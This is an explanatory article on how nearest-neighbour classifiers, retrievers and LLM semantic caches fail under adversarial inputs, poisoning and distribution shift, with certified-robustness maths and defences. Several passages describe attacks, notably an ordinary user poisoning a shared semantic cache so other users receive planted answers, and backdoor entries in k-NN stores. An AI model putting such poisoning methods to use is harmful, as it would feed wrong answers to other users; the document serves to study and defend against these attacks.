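# How nearest-neighbour and cache lookups fail under attack and distribution shift

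## How do these lookups work, and where can they go wrong?

A nearest-neighbour lookup finds the stored example most similar to a new input and reuses the answer saved with it. Image search, recommendation services and chatbots use versions of this method. It needs no explicit rules about the task, but it assumes that inputs close together should get the same answer. Some inputs happen to violate this assumption, and an attacker can deliberately create more.

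A nearest-neighbour classifier, or k-NN, stores labelled examples and gives a new input the majority label of its k closest examples. With k = 1, it copies the label of the closest one. A document retriever stores passages of text and returns the closest few. These now often go to a language model, which reads them before writing an answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A semantic cache sits in front of a language model and stores past questions with the model's answers. When a new question is close enough to an old one, the cache returns the old answer, which saves the operator the cost of running the model. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems*, report that Azure, AWS and Alibaba all offer semantic caching as a built-in feature. In each of these systems, a stored entry consists of a key for matching and the label, passage or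 answer that the system returns on a match.

Ordinary caches require the new key to be identical to a stored one. *Cache Me, Catch You* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) calls this exact matching and contrasts it with similarity matching, where the new key only has to be close enough to a stored one. Similarity matching allows an old answer to be reused for a reworded question, but also for a different question.

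### From question to answer

Suppose someone types "can you tell me more about GitHub". An embedding model first turns the sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to be close to the lists for similar sentences. *VIBE* (Jääsaari, Hyvönen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for vector search, was built using sentence-embedding models that produce between 384 and 1,024 numbers per text. One can picture each list as an arrow from the origin in a space with that many dimensions.

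The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two arrows a and b:

s(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Many systems scale every embedding to length 1. Cosine similarity, Euclidean distance and the inner product then all rank neighbours in the same order, as Jääsaari and colleagues note. The choice between them still matters a good deal for setting thresholds, as we will see with GPTCache's settings.

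The search compares the query's embedding with the stored keys and returns the k closest. A k-NN classifier then picks the most common label among them. If k is 5 and three of the five nearest stored questions are labelled "software" while two are labelled "company news", the answer is "software". A plain k-NN classifier has no minimum similarity, so an input far from everything in the store still gets a label. A retriever passes its top few passages to a language model, which may make good use of a poor passage, ignore it or repeat its errors. A semantic cache accepts the best match only if its similarity reaches a set threshold. It then returns the stored answer word for word, without a model processing the question again.

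Wu, Wang and colleagues describe GPTCache as the first and largest open-source semantic cache. They say it uses an embedding search to pick candidates, then a second, more accurate model to score each candidate against the new question. If the best candidate's score reaches the threshold, the cache returns that candidate's answer. Otherwise the question goes to the language model, and the cache stores the new question and answer. GPTCache's source code sets the threshold at 0.8 by default.

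The second check is weaker in practice than this outline suggests. By default, GPTCache asks its vector store for only one candidate, so the second model can reject that candidate but cannot choose a better one. The second model is also optional. GPTCache's *How to better configure your cache* (2023) recommends that beginners reuse the search distance as the score, which it describes as "simple, fast, but not very accurate". The best evaluator GPTCache's developers had found was a cross-encoder, a model that reads both questions together and scores the pair. The default cross-encoder, according to the GPTCache reference page, is trained on duplicate questions from Quora. According to Wu, Wang and colleagues, the three cloud services use one embedding model for both phases, so their second phase only picks the highest-scoring candidate.

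In the first of the guide's two short runs, which used distance as the score, "what's github" took 12.23 seconds because the language model had to answer it. Three rewordings, including "can you tell me more about GitHub", each returned the first answer verbatim in 0.64 seconds or less. In the second run, the developers used a small model to compare the questions directly, with a threshold of 0.75, and the request for more took 33.38 seconds and produced a new answer. Whether the cache should have reused the first answer depends on what the person wanted, since someone who asks for more may already have read it.

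Lookups also depend on which entries the cache keeps. GPTCache holds 1,000 entries by default and, when full, removes the least recently used. Every hit counts as use, so a popular entry stays even if its answer is wrong. An operator can switch to first-in-first-out removal, which Wu, Wang and colleagues assume in their model of the system. Under that policy, popular entries stay no longer than others. Cloud services also delete entries by age; Alibaba's default limit is ten seconds.

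### How the search saves work, and how to score it

Comparing a query with every stored key is exact, and it takes little compute for a thousand entries. GPTCache does this by default, using a "flat" index in the vector-search library Faiss. For a store as large as the biggest collection in the VIBE benchmark, which has about 21 million vectors, operators usually use an approximate index, which examines only part of the store. A graph index links each entry to some of its near neighbours and follows the links towards the query. A clustering index groups the entries beforehand and searches only the groups closest to the query. A hashing index sorts entries into buckets, using functions that tend to put nearby vectors together, and checks only the buckets those functions assign to the query. A tree index divides the space into regions and searches a few of them.

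If an operator replaces GPTCache's default store with pgvector, a vector-search extension of the PostgreSQL database, the default settings divide the entries into 100 clusters and search 10 of them. If the clusters are of similar size, each lookup avoids searching about nine tenths of the entries.

Recall is the share of a query's true k nearest neighbours that the search returns, so finding nine of the true ten gives a recall of 0.9. Benchmarks usually report the average over many queries, which doesn't show how the misses are spread across them. An average recall of 0.95 could mean that every query loses one neighbour in twenty, or that one query in twenty loses all of them. For a cache that looks only at the single nearest entry, recall on any one query is either 0 or 1.

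Caches are also measured by their hit rate, the share of lookups that the store answers, and their false-hit rate, the share of hits that are false, meaning the stored answer is wrong for the new question. If 400 of 1,000 questions hit and 20 of those get a wrong answer, the hit rate is 40% and the false-hit rate is 5%. Dividing the same 20 by all 1,000 questions gives 2%, so two published rates are comparable only if they use the same denominator. Lowering the threshold raises the hit rate and usually the number of false hits.

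*The Faiss Library* (2024) describes an "embedding contract" in which the embedding model has to place inputs so that distance reflects their similarity for the task, and the index has to find neighbours as accurately as it can under that distance. Recall measures only how accurately the index finds neighbours, not whether those neighbours are useful. Even with perfect recall, every hit can be false if the model has put different questions in the same place.

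### What a threshold permits

A cosine similarity threshold of 0.8 is looser than it sounds. If a cache accepts matches with a similarity of at least τ, each stored entry matches every query within an angle of arccos τ, which is 36.9 degrees for τ = 0.8. These queries fill a cap on the sphere, centred on the entry.

Two queries can sit on opposite sides of that cap. Angles on a sphere obey the triangle inequality, a fact that *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* (2021) uses to speed up searches: the angle between two queries is at most the sum of their angles to any third point. Both queries can therefore match the same entry while standing 73.7 degrees apart. The lowest possible similarity between them is

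cos(2 arccos τ) = 2τ² − 1

which at τ = 0.8 comes to 0.28. If one of those queries were itself the stored entry, the other would fall far short of a hit.

| Cosine threshold | Widest angle from the entry | Lowest similarity between two queries that hit it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 53.1° | −0.28 |
| 0.80 | 36.9° | 0.28 |
| 0.90 | 25.8° | 0.62 |
| 0.95 | 18.2° | 0.81 |

These are limits on what the rule allows. How often real questions come near them depends on how the embedding model spreads its outputs and how many other entries lie nearby. A query at the edge of one cap may be closer to the centre of another, but in a sparsely filled cache there is no closer entry to match.

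The row for 0.60 is included because of GPTCache, whose threshold is a fraction of the evaluator's score range. A threshold of 0.8 therefore has the meaning a reader would expect only with some evaluators. GPTCache's distance evaluator computes its score as 4 minus the distance, so the default of 0.8 requires a score of 3.2 and admits any distance up to 0.8. The distance appears to be squared Euclidean, because 4 is the largest squared distance between two vectors of length 1 and GPTCache sums squared differences in a related evaluator. For such vectors, the squared distance equals 2 − 2s, where s is the cosine similarity. If so, the default accepts cosine similarities down to 0.6, and two questions whose embeddings are more than 100 degrees apart could in principle match the same cached question and receive the same answer. The comment documenting the setting says that 0 gives no hits and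 1 returns everything, but the code that applies the threshold does the opposite.

A cross-encoder removes the caps, because the final score no longer depends on the angle between two embeddings. Any errors the cross-encoder makes then become cache errors.

### Four ways to fail

A lookup can return the wrong thing in four ways:

1. Someone moves the query towards a wrong entry.
2. Someone plants a wrong entry near queries that other people will send later.
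3. The search misses the true nearest neighbour.
4. The search finds the true nearest neighbour, but its answer does not fit the query.

The first two need an attacker, and it matters how much the attacker can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the system's internals, such as the embedding model, the stored entries or the threshold. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs. The distinction can blur in practice, because many operators use public embedding models with default settings, and an attacker who guesses the model can run their own copy.

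An attacker can move the query by changing only their own input, which can be enough to fool a classifier. For example, someone sending a forbidden image wants the filter to mislabel it, and a small change to the image may make an example with the wrong label its nearest neighbour. An attacker with white-box access can calculate that change, while one without it has to try variations and watch the label. Moving the query achieves little against a cache, because the person who changes the question is the one who gets the wrong answer.

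Planting an entry solves that problem for the attacker, who then needs a way to write to the store. For a classifier, this might mean contributing labelled examples, and for a retriever, publishing a page that the operator will index. A shared semantic cache is much easier to write to, since every miss writes an entry and any user can cause a miss. The attacker in Wu, Wang and colleagues' study is an ordinary user who sends questions and reads the replies, with no access to the language model's parameters. Even in the black-box setting, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on all three cloud services.

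The obvious remedy is to keep users' entries apart, so that an attacker's entries can't reach other users. Wu, Ying and colleagues list such isolation among the basic parts of a cache, and GPTCache can restrict matches by session, but only if the calling program supplies one. Isolation removes most of the savings, however, because they come from reusing answers across users. As Wu, Wang and colleagues point out, one person seldom asks nearly the same question twice.

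A lookup can miss the nearest neighbour without any attacker, because the operator chose an approximate index and limited how much of the store it searches. A change in the queries can make this worse. Jääsaari and colleagues found that general-purpose indexes perform significantly worse on out-of-distribution queries, which come from a different distribution than the stored entries, as when people search a collection of images by typing text. After a miss, a classifier may lose the example that would have changed the vote, and a retriever may leave out the one passage that held the answer. A cache often just fails to hit, in which case the operator pays for a model call and the user gets a proper reply. It is worse if a second-best entry also clears the threshold, because the cache then returns that entry's reply instead.

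The misfit answer is the most ordinary of the four, and any honest user can run into it. "How do I delete a repository?" and "How do I restore a deleted repository?" share most of their words but need opposite instructions. Even when two questions are identical, the stored answer may be out of date if it was a price or a weather forecast. Amazon Web Services' *Best practices* for its ElastiCache service recommends semantic caching for repeated queries with fairly stable answers and warns that highly dynamic ones are often poor candidates. GPTCache offers an evaluator that ignores entries older than a set age, one day by default, which helps with forecasts but not with the two repository questions. Searching more of the store doesn't help with those either. It can make the error more likely, because an inexact search sometimes misses the misleading entry, and the question then goes to the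 model.

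## How far must an input move to change a nearest-neighbour answer?

An attacker who can change only their own query must move it until the closest stored entry has a different label. For 1-NN, a short calculation gives a distance within which no move can change the answer. This distance, called a certified radius, is backed by a proof, whereas a failed attack shows only that one attacker did not succeed.

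Let a be the distance from the query to the closest entry with the current label, and b the distance to the closest entry with any other label. Now move the query by a distance m. By the triangle inequality, its distance to any fixed entry changes by at most m. The nearest entry with the current label is therefore at most a + m away, and every entry with another label is at least b − m away. The answer stays the same if a + m < b − m, which means

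m < (b − a)/2

Hagai and Weiss (2024), in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, use this argument for Euclidean distance. It works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, including the angle between two embeddings, provided that the move is an angle too. (When a neural network computes the embedding, a small edit to the original image or text can be a large move in that space.)

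Suppose the store has an entry labelled A at (0,0) and one labelled B at (4,0). The answer changes at the vertical line halfway between them. A query at (1,0) is a = 1 from the first entry and b = 3 from the second, so the bound, (b − a)/2, is 1, which equals the distance to the line. For a query at (1,2), a is about 2.24 and b about 3.61, so the bound is only about 0.68, although the line is still 1 away.

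The bound is too low at (1,2) because it assumes the query can move directly away from A and directly towards B at the same time, which is possible only if the query lies on the segment between them. For two entries a distance D apart, the exact distance to the halfway line is (b² − a²)/(2D), which equals (b − a)/2 multiplied by (a + b)/D. The multiplier is at least 1, since a + b is never less than D, and at (1,2) it is 1.46.

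*Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* (2026) gives a version for larger k. If the input moves less than half the gap between the distances to the k-th and (k+1)-th closest entries, the same k entries vote and the answer can't change. In a crowded store that gap may be tiny. The bound also treats every change in the voting entries as a possible change of answer, even when one "software" entry replaces another and the vote stays the same.

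### The exact minimum

Each entry in a store has a Voronoi cell, the region of points closer to it than to any other entry. The smallest move that changes the answer takes the query to the nearest cell with a different label. Computing all the cells is infeasible for images because the work grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019) showed in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* how to find the smallest move without computing every cell.

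Call the query z and the move δ. Pick one entry x_j from another class, and require the moved query to be at least as close to it as to every entry x_i of the current class:

‖z + δ − x_j‖² ≤ ‖z + δ − x_i‖²

Expanding both sides produces the term ‖δ‖² on each, and the two cancel. The remaining condition is linear in δ:

δ·(x_j − x_i) ≥ (‖z − x_j‖² − ‖z − x_i‖²)/2

Geometrically, the query must end up on x_j's side of the flat boundary halfway between x_j and each entry x_i of the current class. Finding the shortest δ that satisfies all these conditions is a convex quadratic programme, which a computer can solve exactly in polynomial time. The attacker solves one for each entry of another class and keeps the shortest move. The move doesn't have to make x_j closer than the other entries outside the current class, because the answer also changes if one of those is closest.

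Wang, Liu and colleagues showed that the shortest move doesn't always lie on a straight line towards an entry of another class, contrary to a claim in an earlier paper by Sitawarin and Wagner. In the two-entry example, moving from (1,2) straight towards (4,0) reaches the halfway line after a distance of 1.20, while moving sideways reaches it after a distance of 1.

Solving the programmes exactly takes time, and a guaranteed lower bound may be enough for verification. Each programme has a dual, a second problem that gives every wall a non-negative weight. Any choice of weights gives a lower bound on the minimum of ½‖δ‖², and therefore a certified radius. Any δ that satisfies the conditions is a working attack and gives an upper bound. The two bounds are equal when both the weights and δ are optimal.

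A third entry makes this concrete. Add another A at (4,4), and put the query at (1,3). To reach B's cell, the query now has to cross two walls, the vertical line x = 2 and the horizontal line y = 2. Each is 1 away, but the nearest point beyond both is the corner (2,2), at a distance of about 1.41. With weights λ₁ and λ₂ on the walls, the dual value is

4λ₁ − 8λ₁² + 4λ₂ − 8λ₂²

If only one wall gets any weight, the best weight is ¼, which gives a value of ½ and certifies a radius of 1. A weight of ¼ on each of the two walls gives a value of 1 and certifies a radius of √2, which is the exact answer. The triangle inequality alone certifies a radius of only 0.54.

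Putting weight on a single wall is useful in practice because the result can be computed directly from a formula. For each entry of another class, we compute the distance from the input to the farthest wall in the way. The result is the smallest of these distances, and it is never worse than (b − a)/2.

Wang, Liu and colleagues also used this formula to speed up the exact calculation. Each test image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, needs about 54,000 programmes, one for each training image with a different label. They sorted these by distance and skipped every one whose lower bound exceeded the smallest change found so far, which left an average of 2.53 to solve. Over 100 correctly classified test images, the mean smallest change was 1.491 in Euclidean distance. The quick lower bound averaged 1.370, and an older attack that moves towards a nearby image of another class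 needed 1.851.

Older attacks therefore made 1-NN look safer than it was. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, developed an exact attack based on the same geometry, which also works on decision trees. They tested it on nine two-class datasets, measuring the size of a change by the largest change to any one feature. On six of the nine, the exact attack on 1-NN needed about half as much change as the best earlier attack, or less. A defence tested only with the earlier attacks could have appeared twice as strong as it was.

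*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) describes how attacks on neural networks follow gradients towards a small change that succeeds, and how each attack gives only an upper bound on the smallest such change. If an attack fails, the network may be robust or the attack may be poor. With 1-NN, one can determine which is the case.

Wang, Liu and colleagues compared 1-NN with a small convolutional network, allowing the attacker to change each pixel by up to 0.1. On MNIST, 1-NN's error rate rose from 3.41% to 27.06%, an exact figure, while the network's rose from 1.07% to at least 81.68%. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, 1-NN had little advantage under attack, with an error rate of 78.25% compared with at least 81.85% for the network. On unaltered Fashion-MNIST images, 1-NN also made far more errors than the network, 23.47% compared with 9.36%.

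The exact smallest change takes more computation to find when more neighbours vote. The number of regions grows roughly as n^k for n entries, because any group of k entries might be the nearest neighbours somewhere. Wang, Liu and colleagues therefore computed only upper and lower bounds for larger k. For telling the digit 0 from the digit 8, the mean smallest change lay between 2.27 and 2.49 at k = 1, and between 2.18 and 3.79 at k = 9. They describe these bounds as tight, but the range at k = 9 is too wide to show whether the extra neighbours made the answer harder to change. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) uses the smallest change to explain an answer. How hard it is to compute depends on the distance function and on whether the features are continuous or discrete. Some worst-case results are discouraging, but general-purpose solvers can find the smallest change in practice.

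### How many neighbours should vote?

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018) showed in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* that adding voters makes an answer harder to change only if k, the number of voters, grows quickly with the size of the store. More voters do keep one odd entry from deciding the answer. But with any fixed k, the distance an attacker must move an input shrinks towards zero as the store grows, wherever labels are noisy, meaning that the same kind of input sometimes has one label and sometimes the other.

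If one label in ten is wrong at random and k is 3, the chance that a given point's three nearest entries are all mislabelled is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. If a small neighbourhood of the query contains 10,000 separate clumps of three entries, about ten of them will be entirely mislabelled, and an attacker only has to reach one. As the store grows, more clumps fit into any neighbourhood, however small, so the nearest mislabelled one gets closer to the query. Raising k to 5 makes entirely mislabelled clumps a hundred times rarer, but a large enough store will still have one near the query.

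With 10% label noise, 1-NN's accuracy approaches 82% as the store grows, while the best possible classifier reaches 90%. An operator who measured only accuracy would see a respectable result and miss that an attacker could fool the classifier with almost no change to the input.

The problem goes away if k grows at least as fast as √(d n log n), where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of entries. The neighbourhoods are then large enough that, with high probability, the average label in every one is close to its expected value, so the attacker has no bad clump to find. As n tends to infinity, k-NN becomes robust wherever the Bayes optimal classifier (the most accurate classifier possible for the data) is robust.

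The formula gives a k of nearly 23,000 for MNIST's 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, before any constant factor. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri consider this too high to use. They proved that such a large k is sufficient but left open whether it is necessary, so a moderate k may do better than the theorem guarantees.

In *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) also find theoretical grounds for extra averaging under attack, but for a classifier that divides the space into cells and fits a polynomial to the labels in each. They show that, up to a factor of two, the extra error under attack depends on the classifier's ordinary excess error and the chance that an input has a decision boundary within the attacker's reach. Small cells can follow the data closely, but they tend to produce a ragged boundary that passes near many inputs. In a simple case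 with plentiful data, the best cell width is proportional to the square root of the attack radius. Ignoring constants, if an attacker can move an input by 0.01, the cells should be 0.1 wide. Even a classifier that knew the true distribution would have some extra error in the worst case, because some inputs lie close to a real change of label.

### Removing conflicting entries

If a huge k is impractical, an operator can clean the store and keep k = 1. The aim is to make (b − a)/2 large, so queries should fall close to some entry (small a) and entries with different labels should be far apart (large b).

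Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri's modified 1-NN works towards this by cleaning the training set in three steps. First, it finds the majority label among a fairly large group of neighbours around each stored entry, and accepts that label only if the majority is clear. Second, it protects an entry if the entry's own label matches its accepted label and every entry within a distance r has the same accepted label. Third, it keeps all the protected entries and as many of the others as it can without leaving two entries with different labels within r of each other. It then runs ordinary 1-NN on the remaining entries to answer new queries. The large group of neighbours is used only during cleaning. The settings in their experiments come to about 157 neighbours for a training set of 2,000.

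They tested it on an artificial two-dimensional dataset, on the digits 1 and 7 from MNIST, and on abalones classified as old or young from seven measurements. Under white-box attacks, it beat ordinary 1-NN at every attack size on the artificial and abalone data. On the digits, it did slightly worse against small changes and better against large ones. That fits the theory, because 2,000 images are few for a space of 784 dimensions, so many queries will be far from any entry. The attacks were not exact, so the measured accuracies may be too high.

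Yang and colleagues proposed a simpler method, adversarial pruning, which removes as few entries as possible so that any two remaining entries with different labels are at least 2r apart. The method links every pair that breaks this rule, then finds the smallest set of entries whose removal eliminates all the links. With two classes, a standard matching algorithm does this efficiently. With three or more, finding the smallest set is NP-hard, and in practice infeasible for large stores, but a greedy method removes at most twice as many entries as necessary. The safety guarantee still holds, because removing any set that eliminates the links leaves the classes separated.

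If a new query is a distance a from the nearest remaining entry, every entry with another label is at least 2r − a away, so the certified radius is at least r − a. The radius is therefore at least r for a query that coincides with a remaining entry, and pruning gives no guarantee for a query more than r from every entry.

Pruning works well on an isolated labelling mistake. If one wrong entry sits among twenty correct ones, pruning deletes the wrong one because that removes fewer entries. Where the labels are evenly mixed, the choice of which entries to delete is nearly arbitrary. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri rejected the plain largest-subset rule because the surviving subset is unstable even in large samples, so their 2018 method protects confident entries. Yang and colleagues reply that their rule has a better target. It approximates the classifier with the highest possible chance of being both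 correct and robust at radius r, whereas the 2018 method approaches robustness only where the Bayes optimal classifier is robust. In *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020), Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri proved that nearest-neighbour methods with pruning reach that target as the sample grows.

In Yang and colleagues' tests, pruning multiplied the average change needed to fool 1-NN by 1.19 to 4.69, depending on the dataset. Pruning matched the 2018 method on four datasets and beat it on five. Adding adversarially altered copies of the training examples to the store usually made 1-NN easier to fool, probably because the copies put more entries with different labels near each other. These scores cover only inputs the classifier got right, so they don't reflect the accuracy lost through pruning.

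### Does 1-NN beat adversarial training?

Adversarial training means training a neural network on inputs altered to fool it. Hagai and Weiss compared 1-NN with TRADES, a leading adversarial training method, on 135 tasks. Each task was to distinguish two classes from the same dataset, such as dog and frog. The tasks covered every pair of classes in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 (a set of small colour photographs), which have ten classes each.

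On CIFAR-10, they let one attacker change every pixel value by up to 8/255. The other could make any change with a Euclidean length of up to 1.74, the length of the first attacker's largest possible change. For the other two datasets, the limits were 0.3 per pixel and a Euclidean length of 8.4. TRADES trained against the per-pixel attacker, and the version shown here had its settings tuned for each pair.

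| CIFAR-10, mean accuracy over 45 pairs | 1-NN | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered test images | 75.1% | 92.7% |
| Per-pixel changes up to 8/255 | 58.8% | 73.4% |
| Changes of total length up to 1.74 | 53.0% | 27.9% |
| Average of the two attacks | 55.8% | 50.6% |

1-NN thus did worse than TRADES on the attack that TRADES had trained for, but better on the other. Hagai and Weiss found a similar pattern with 69 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust models. All had trained against per-pixel changes to CIFAR-10 images. 1-NN beat almost all of them when the attacker was limited by the total length of the change instead, even though some had trained on millions of extra images. Building the 1-NN index took 0.34 seconds, while training TRADES on one CIFAR-10 pair took more than two hours.

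1-NN's 53.0% is barely better than the score from a constant answer. In a two-class task with equal numbers of each class, a program that always answered "dog" would score 50%, and no attacker could lower that. TRADES's average of 50.6% is almost the same. A ten-class task would give a more informative comparison, because a constant answer would score only 10%, but it would also be harder for 1-NN. Adding classes can bring the nearest wrong entry closer but never move it farther away, so b cannot grow. Wang, Liu and colleagues had already warned that 1-NN makes too many ordinary errors on the full CIFAR-10 task to compete with neural networks.

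The total-length changes arguably differ from those the networks trained on by more than the slight amount Hagai and Weiss describe. A budget of 1.74 lets the attacker push three colour values from 0 to 1, which the per-pixel limit forbids, and RobustBench's leaderboard for total length uses a budget of 0.5. However, Hagai and Weiss checked by eye that changes of this size left the CIFAR-10 category recognisable, so a good classifier ought to withstand them. The results are good evidence that training against one kind of change may not protect against another.

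The MNIST figures contradict each other. Hagai and Weiss report that 1-NN kept 79.4% accuracy on test images under per-pixel changes and 85.4% under total-length changes, and they say that robust accuracy for 1-NN can be calculated exactly. But every change within the 0.3 per-pixel limit has a total length of at most 8.4, so the second attacker can make every change the first can, and exact accuracy on the same images can't be higher against the second. Wang, Liu and colleagues' results also make 85.4% hard to believe. For 0 against 8, they fooled 1-NN on each of 100 images with changes averaging 2.49 in length. If both teams used the same pixel scale, no more than 30 of those images could have withstood every change up to 8.4. The CIFAR-10 averages don't contradict each other in this way, but they too would benefit from an independent check, and no direct replication seems to have appeared.

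Hagai and Weiss present 1-NN on raw pixels as a baseline and do not recommend it for image classification. They hope that nearest-neighbour methods in better feature spaces will combine its robustness with higher accuracy.

### How many bad entries can a vote survive?

So far the store has stayed fixed while the query moved. An attacker who can write to the store may not need to move any query, and (b − a)/2 offers no protection because the attacker can make b as small as they like by planting an entry. Taking a vote among several neighbours offers some protection against planted entries.

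The five nearest entries to the earlier question were split three to two, "software" against "company news". If the attacker changes one "software" label to "company news", the vote flips. Planting a new "company news" entry among the five nearest can do the same, because it pushes out the farthest of them, which may be a "software" entry. Either way, one bad entry can cut the winner's lead by two votes. If the vote had been five to nothing, it would have taken three bad entries to flip the answer.

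Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, turned this count into a certificate. If the winning label has s_a votes and the runner-up s_b, the answer is safe against any

⌈(s_a − s_b)/2⌉ − 1

changes to the store, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and each change adds, removes or alters one entry. If ties go to the current winner, an even gap tolerates one more. The certificate makes no assumption about where the attacker puts the entries or how well they know the system. It also covers backdoor attacks, in which the attacker plants entries that respond to a particular mark in the query. The operator then counts the votes for the marked query.

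For 1-NN, the gap is 1 and the certificate is 0, so one planted entry can be enough to change the answer. The same is true of a semantic cache that returns only its closest entry.

Jia and colleagues used k = 5,000 to get large certificates. A unanimous vote then survives up to 2,499 bad entries, and surviving 1,000 needs a lead of at least 2,001 votes. But CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images per class, so a unanimous vote for the right class would require every image of that class to be closer to the input than any image of another class. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier is guaranteed to get right whatever the attacker does with a given number of entries. In Jia and colleagues' tests, a smaller k gave higher accuracy on a clean store, but its certified accuracy fell faster as the number of bad entries rose.

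They also tested a variant in which every entry within a fixed distance votes. This allows a stronger calculation over several queries together. An attacker with three bad entries might be able to flip either of two queries but not both, because removing a vote for "cat" from one query does nothing to a second query whose winning label is "dog". Ordinary k-NN doesn't allow this calculation, because each new entry pushes out an old one and can remove votes from many queries at once. With 1,000 bad entries on MNIST, the joint calculation raised the variant's certified accuracy by 15.1%. The result was 22.9% higher than that of bagging, an established certified defence that takes a vote among many separately trained models. This is partly because one bad training example can corrupt several of those models but only one voter in a nearest-neighbour vote.

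All these certificates measure robustness by the number of entries, not the number of attackers, so they help an operator who can limit how many entries one person contributes, for instance by checking who submits labelled examples. If anyone can add unlimited entries, an attacker can add enough to win the vote for any fixed k.

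## Do those guarantees hold when a neural network measures the distance?

The vote-counting certificate depends only on the labels of the nearest entries, so it holds for any fixed embedding model, as long as the attacker's entries don't also help to train that model. The certified radius is harder to carry over. It guarantees that the answer stays the same if the embedding moves less than (b − a)/2, but an attacker edits an image or a sentence, and a small edit can move the embedding a long way.

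Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, prove a simple condition under which the guarantee survives. Suppose the embedding never moves by more than L times the change in the input. A change of size m then moves the embedding by at most Lm, so the answer is safe if Lm < (b − a)/2, which means

m < (b − a)/(2L)

The smallest L for which this holds is the network's Lipschitz constant. Suppose a query has a = 0.4 and b = 0.6, so its embedding can safely move by up to 0.1. If L is 50, the guarantee covers input changes of only up to 0.1/50, or 0.002. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest step in an 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.004, so the guarantee doesn't cover changing even one pixel by one step.

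Such a tiny change may not fool the system. L describes the worst stretching anywhere, and the network may stretch much less around this particular query, though this is hard to check. *Certifying Robustness via Topological Representations* (2025) notes that the constant for a whole deep network is typically very large and may be difficult to compute, and Khan and colleagues cite a proof that computing it exactly is NP-hard even with two layers. An operator can use an upper bound on L instead, but a loose bound makes the radius even smaller. If the operator uses an estimate that is too low, the guarantee may be false.

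Rescaling the embeddings doesn't change the radius, because dividing every embedding by ten also divides L, a and b by ten. To increase the radius, the network has to stretch small changes less while still keeping different classes apart. A network that sent every image to the same point would have L = 0 but couldn't tell the classes apart.

*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) lists other ways to certify a radius. Formal verification analyses the network's calculations directly. Randomised smoothing averages the answers over many noisy copies of the input and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. The paper also lists networks designed so that L has a known limit, which add no computing time when the system answers a query.

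### Text has no small radius

A radius of 0.002 permits no edit to a typed question, because the smallest possible edit is one character, or one word if we count in words. To certify the example above against a single replaced word, the operator would have to show that no replacement moves the embedding by 0.1 or more.

A computer could try every possible replacement of one word in a question. A ten-word question and a vocabulary of 50,000 words give about 500,000 possibilities. Replacing two words gives more than 100 billion, so checking them all quickly becomes impractical.

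It isn't clear that an operator should want this guarantee. Changing every pixel of a photograph very slightly leaves the subject the same, so the right answer doesn't change. But changing the single word "delete" to "restore" in a question about repositories reverses the answer. A cache certified to ignore every one-word edit would therefore get some questions wrong. A useful guarantee would have to cover only a chosen set of edits, such as synonym swaps, and someone would have to decide which swaps preserve the meaning.

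### Checking the neighbours at every layer

An operator without a certificate could still try to detect an attack. A neural network processes an image in a series of layers, each turning the previous layer's output into a new list of numbers. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) proposed looking up the nearest training images at several layers, not just the last, and checking whether their labels agree.

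Suppose an attacker alters a handwritten 6 so that the network classifies it as a 5. The altered image still looks like a 6, so its neighbours at the first layer should mostly be 6s. The small change grows as it passes through the network, and by the last layer the neighbours are 5s. An ordinary 6 should have 6s as neighbours at every layer. To hide this change in neighbours, the attacker would have to bring the image close to stored 5s at every layer. Papernot and McDaniel expected this to be difficult without visibly turning the 6 into a 5, because the first layer responds to simple features of the image and gives the attacker little opportunity to build up a change gradually.

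The method turns this idea into a credibility score. It finds 75 neighbours at each of four layers, or 300 in all. Suppose 30 of them have a label other than "6". The method compares this count with the counts for 750 held-out images, each measured against its correct label. If 150 of those images have 30 or more disagreeing neighbours, the label "6" scores 150/750, or 0.2. The method repeats this for every label, picks the one with the highest score, and reports that score as the credibility of its answer.

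In its first tests, Deep k-Nearest Neighbors barely changed accuracy on unaltered images and recovered much of the accuracy lost to attacks designed for the network alone. One such attack, by Carlini and Wagner, cut the network's accuracy on MNIST to 0.7%, but Deep k-Nearest Neighbors classified 94.4% of the same altered images correctly. Its accuracy was only 16.8% against another attack, the basic iterative method, although most of its wrong answers had low credibility.

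Papernot and McDaniel also tried an adaptive attack, which changed an image so that its first-layer output resembled that of one chosen image from another class. It succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST images with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and on 70.0% of images from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, with changes of up to 0.1. They argued that the successful images were ambiguous or really looked like the new digit, which is a fair reason not to count every one as a failure. But 70% is a high success rate for an attack that targeted only one layer and one stored image.

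### A stronger attack

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, noticed that the attacker doesn't need to imitate any particular image. It is enough if most of the neighbours come from the wrong class. Their attack picks m stored images x_i of that class and looks for a change δ to the input z that minimises

Σ_λ Σ_i σ(‖f_λ(x_i) − f_λ(z + δ)‖ − η_λ)

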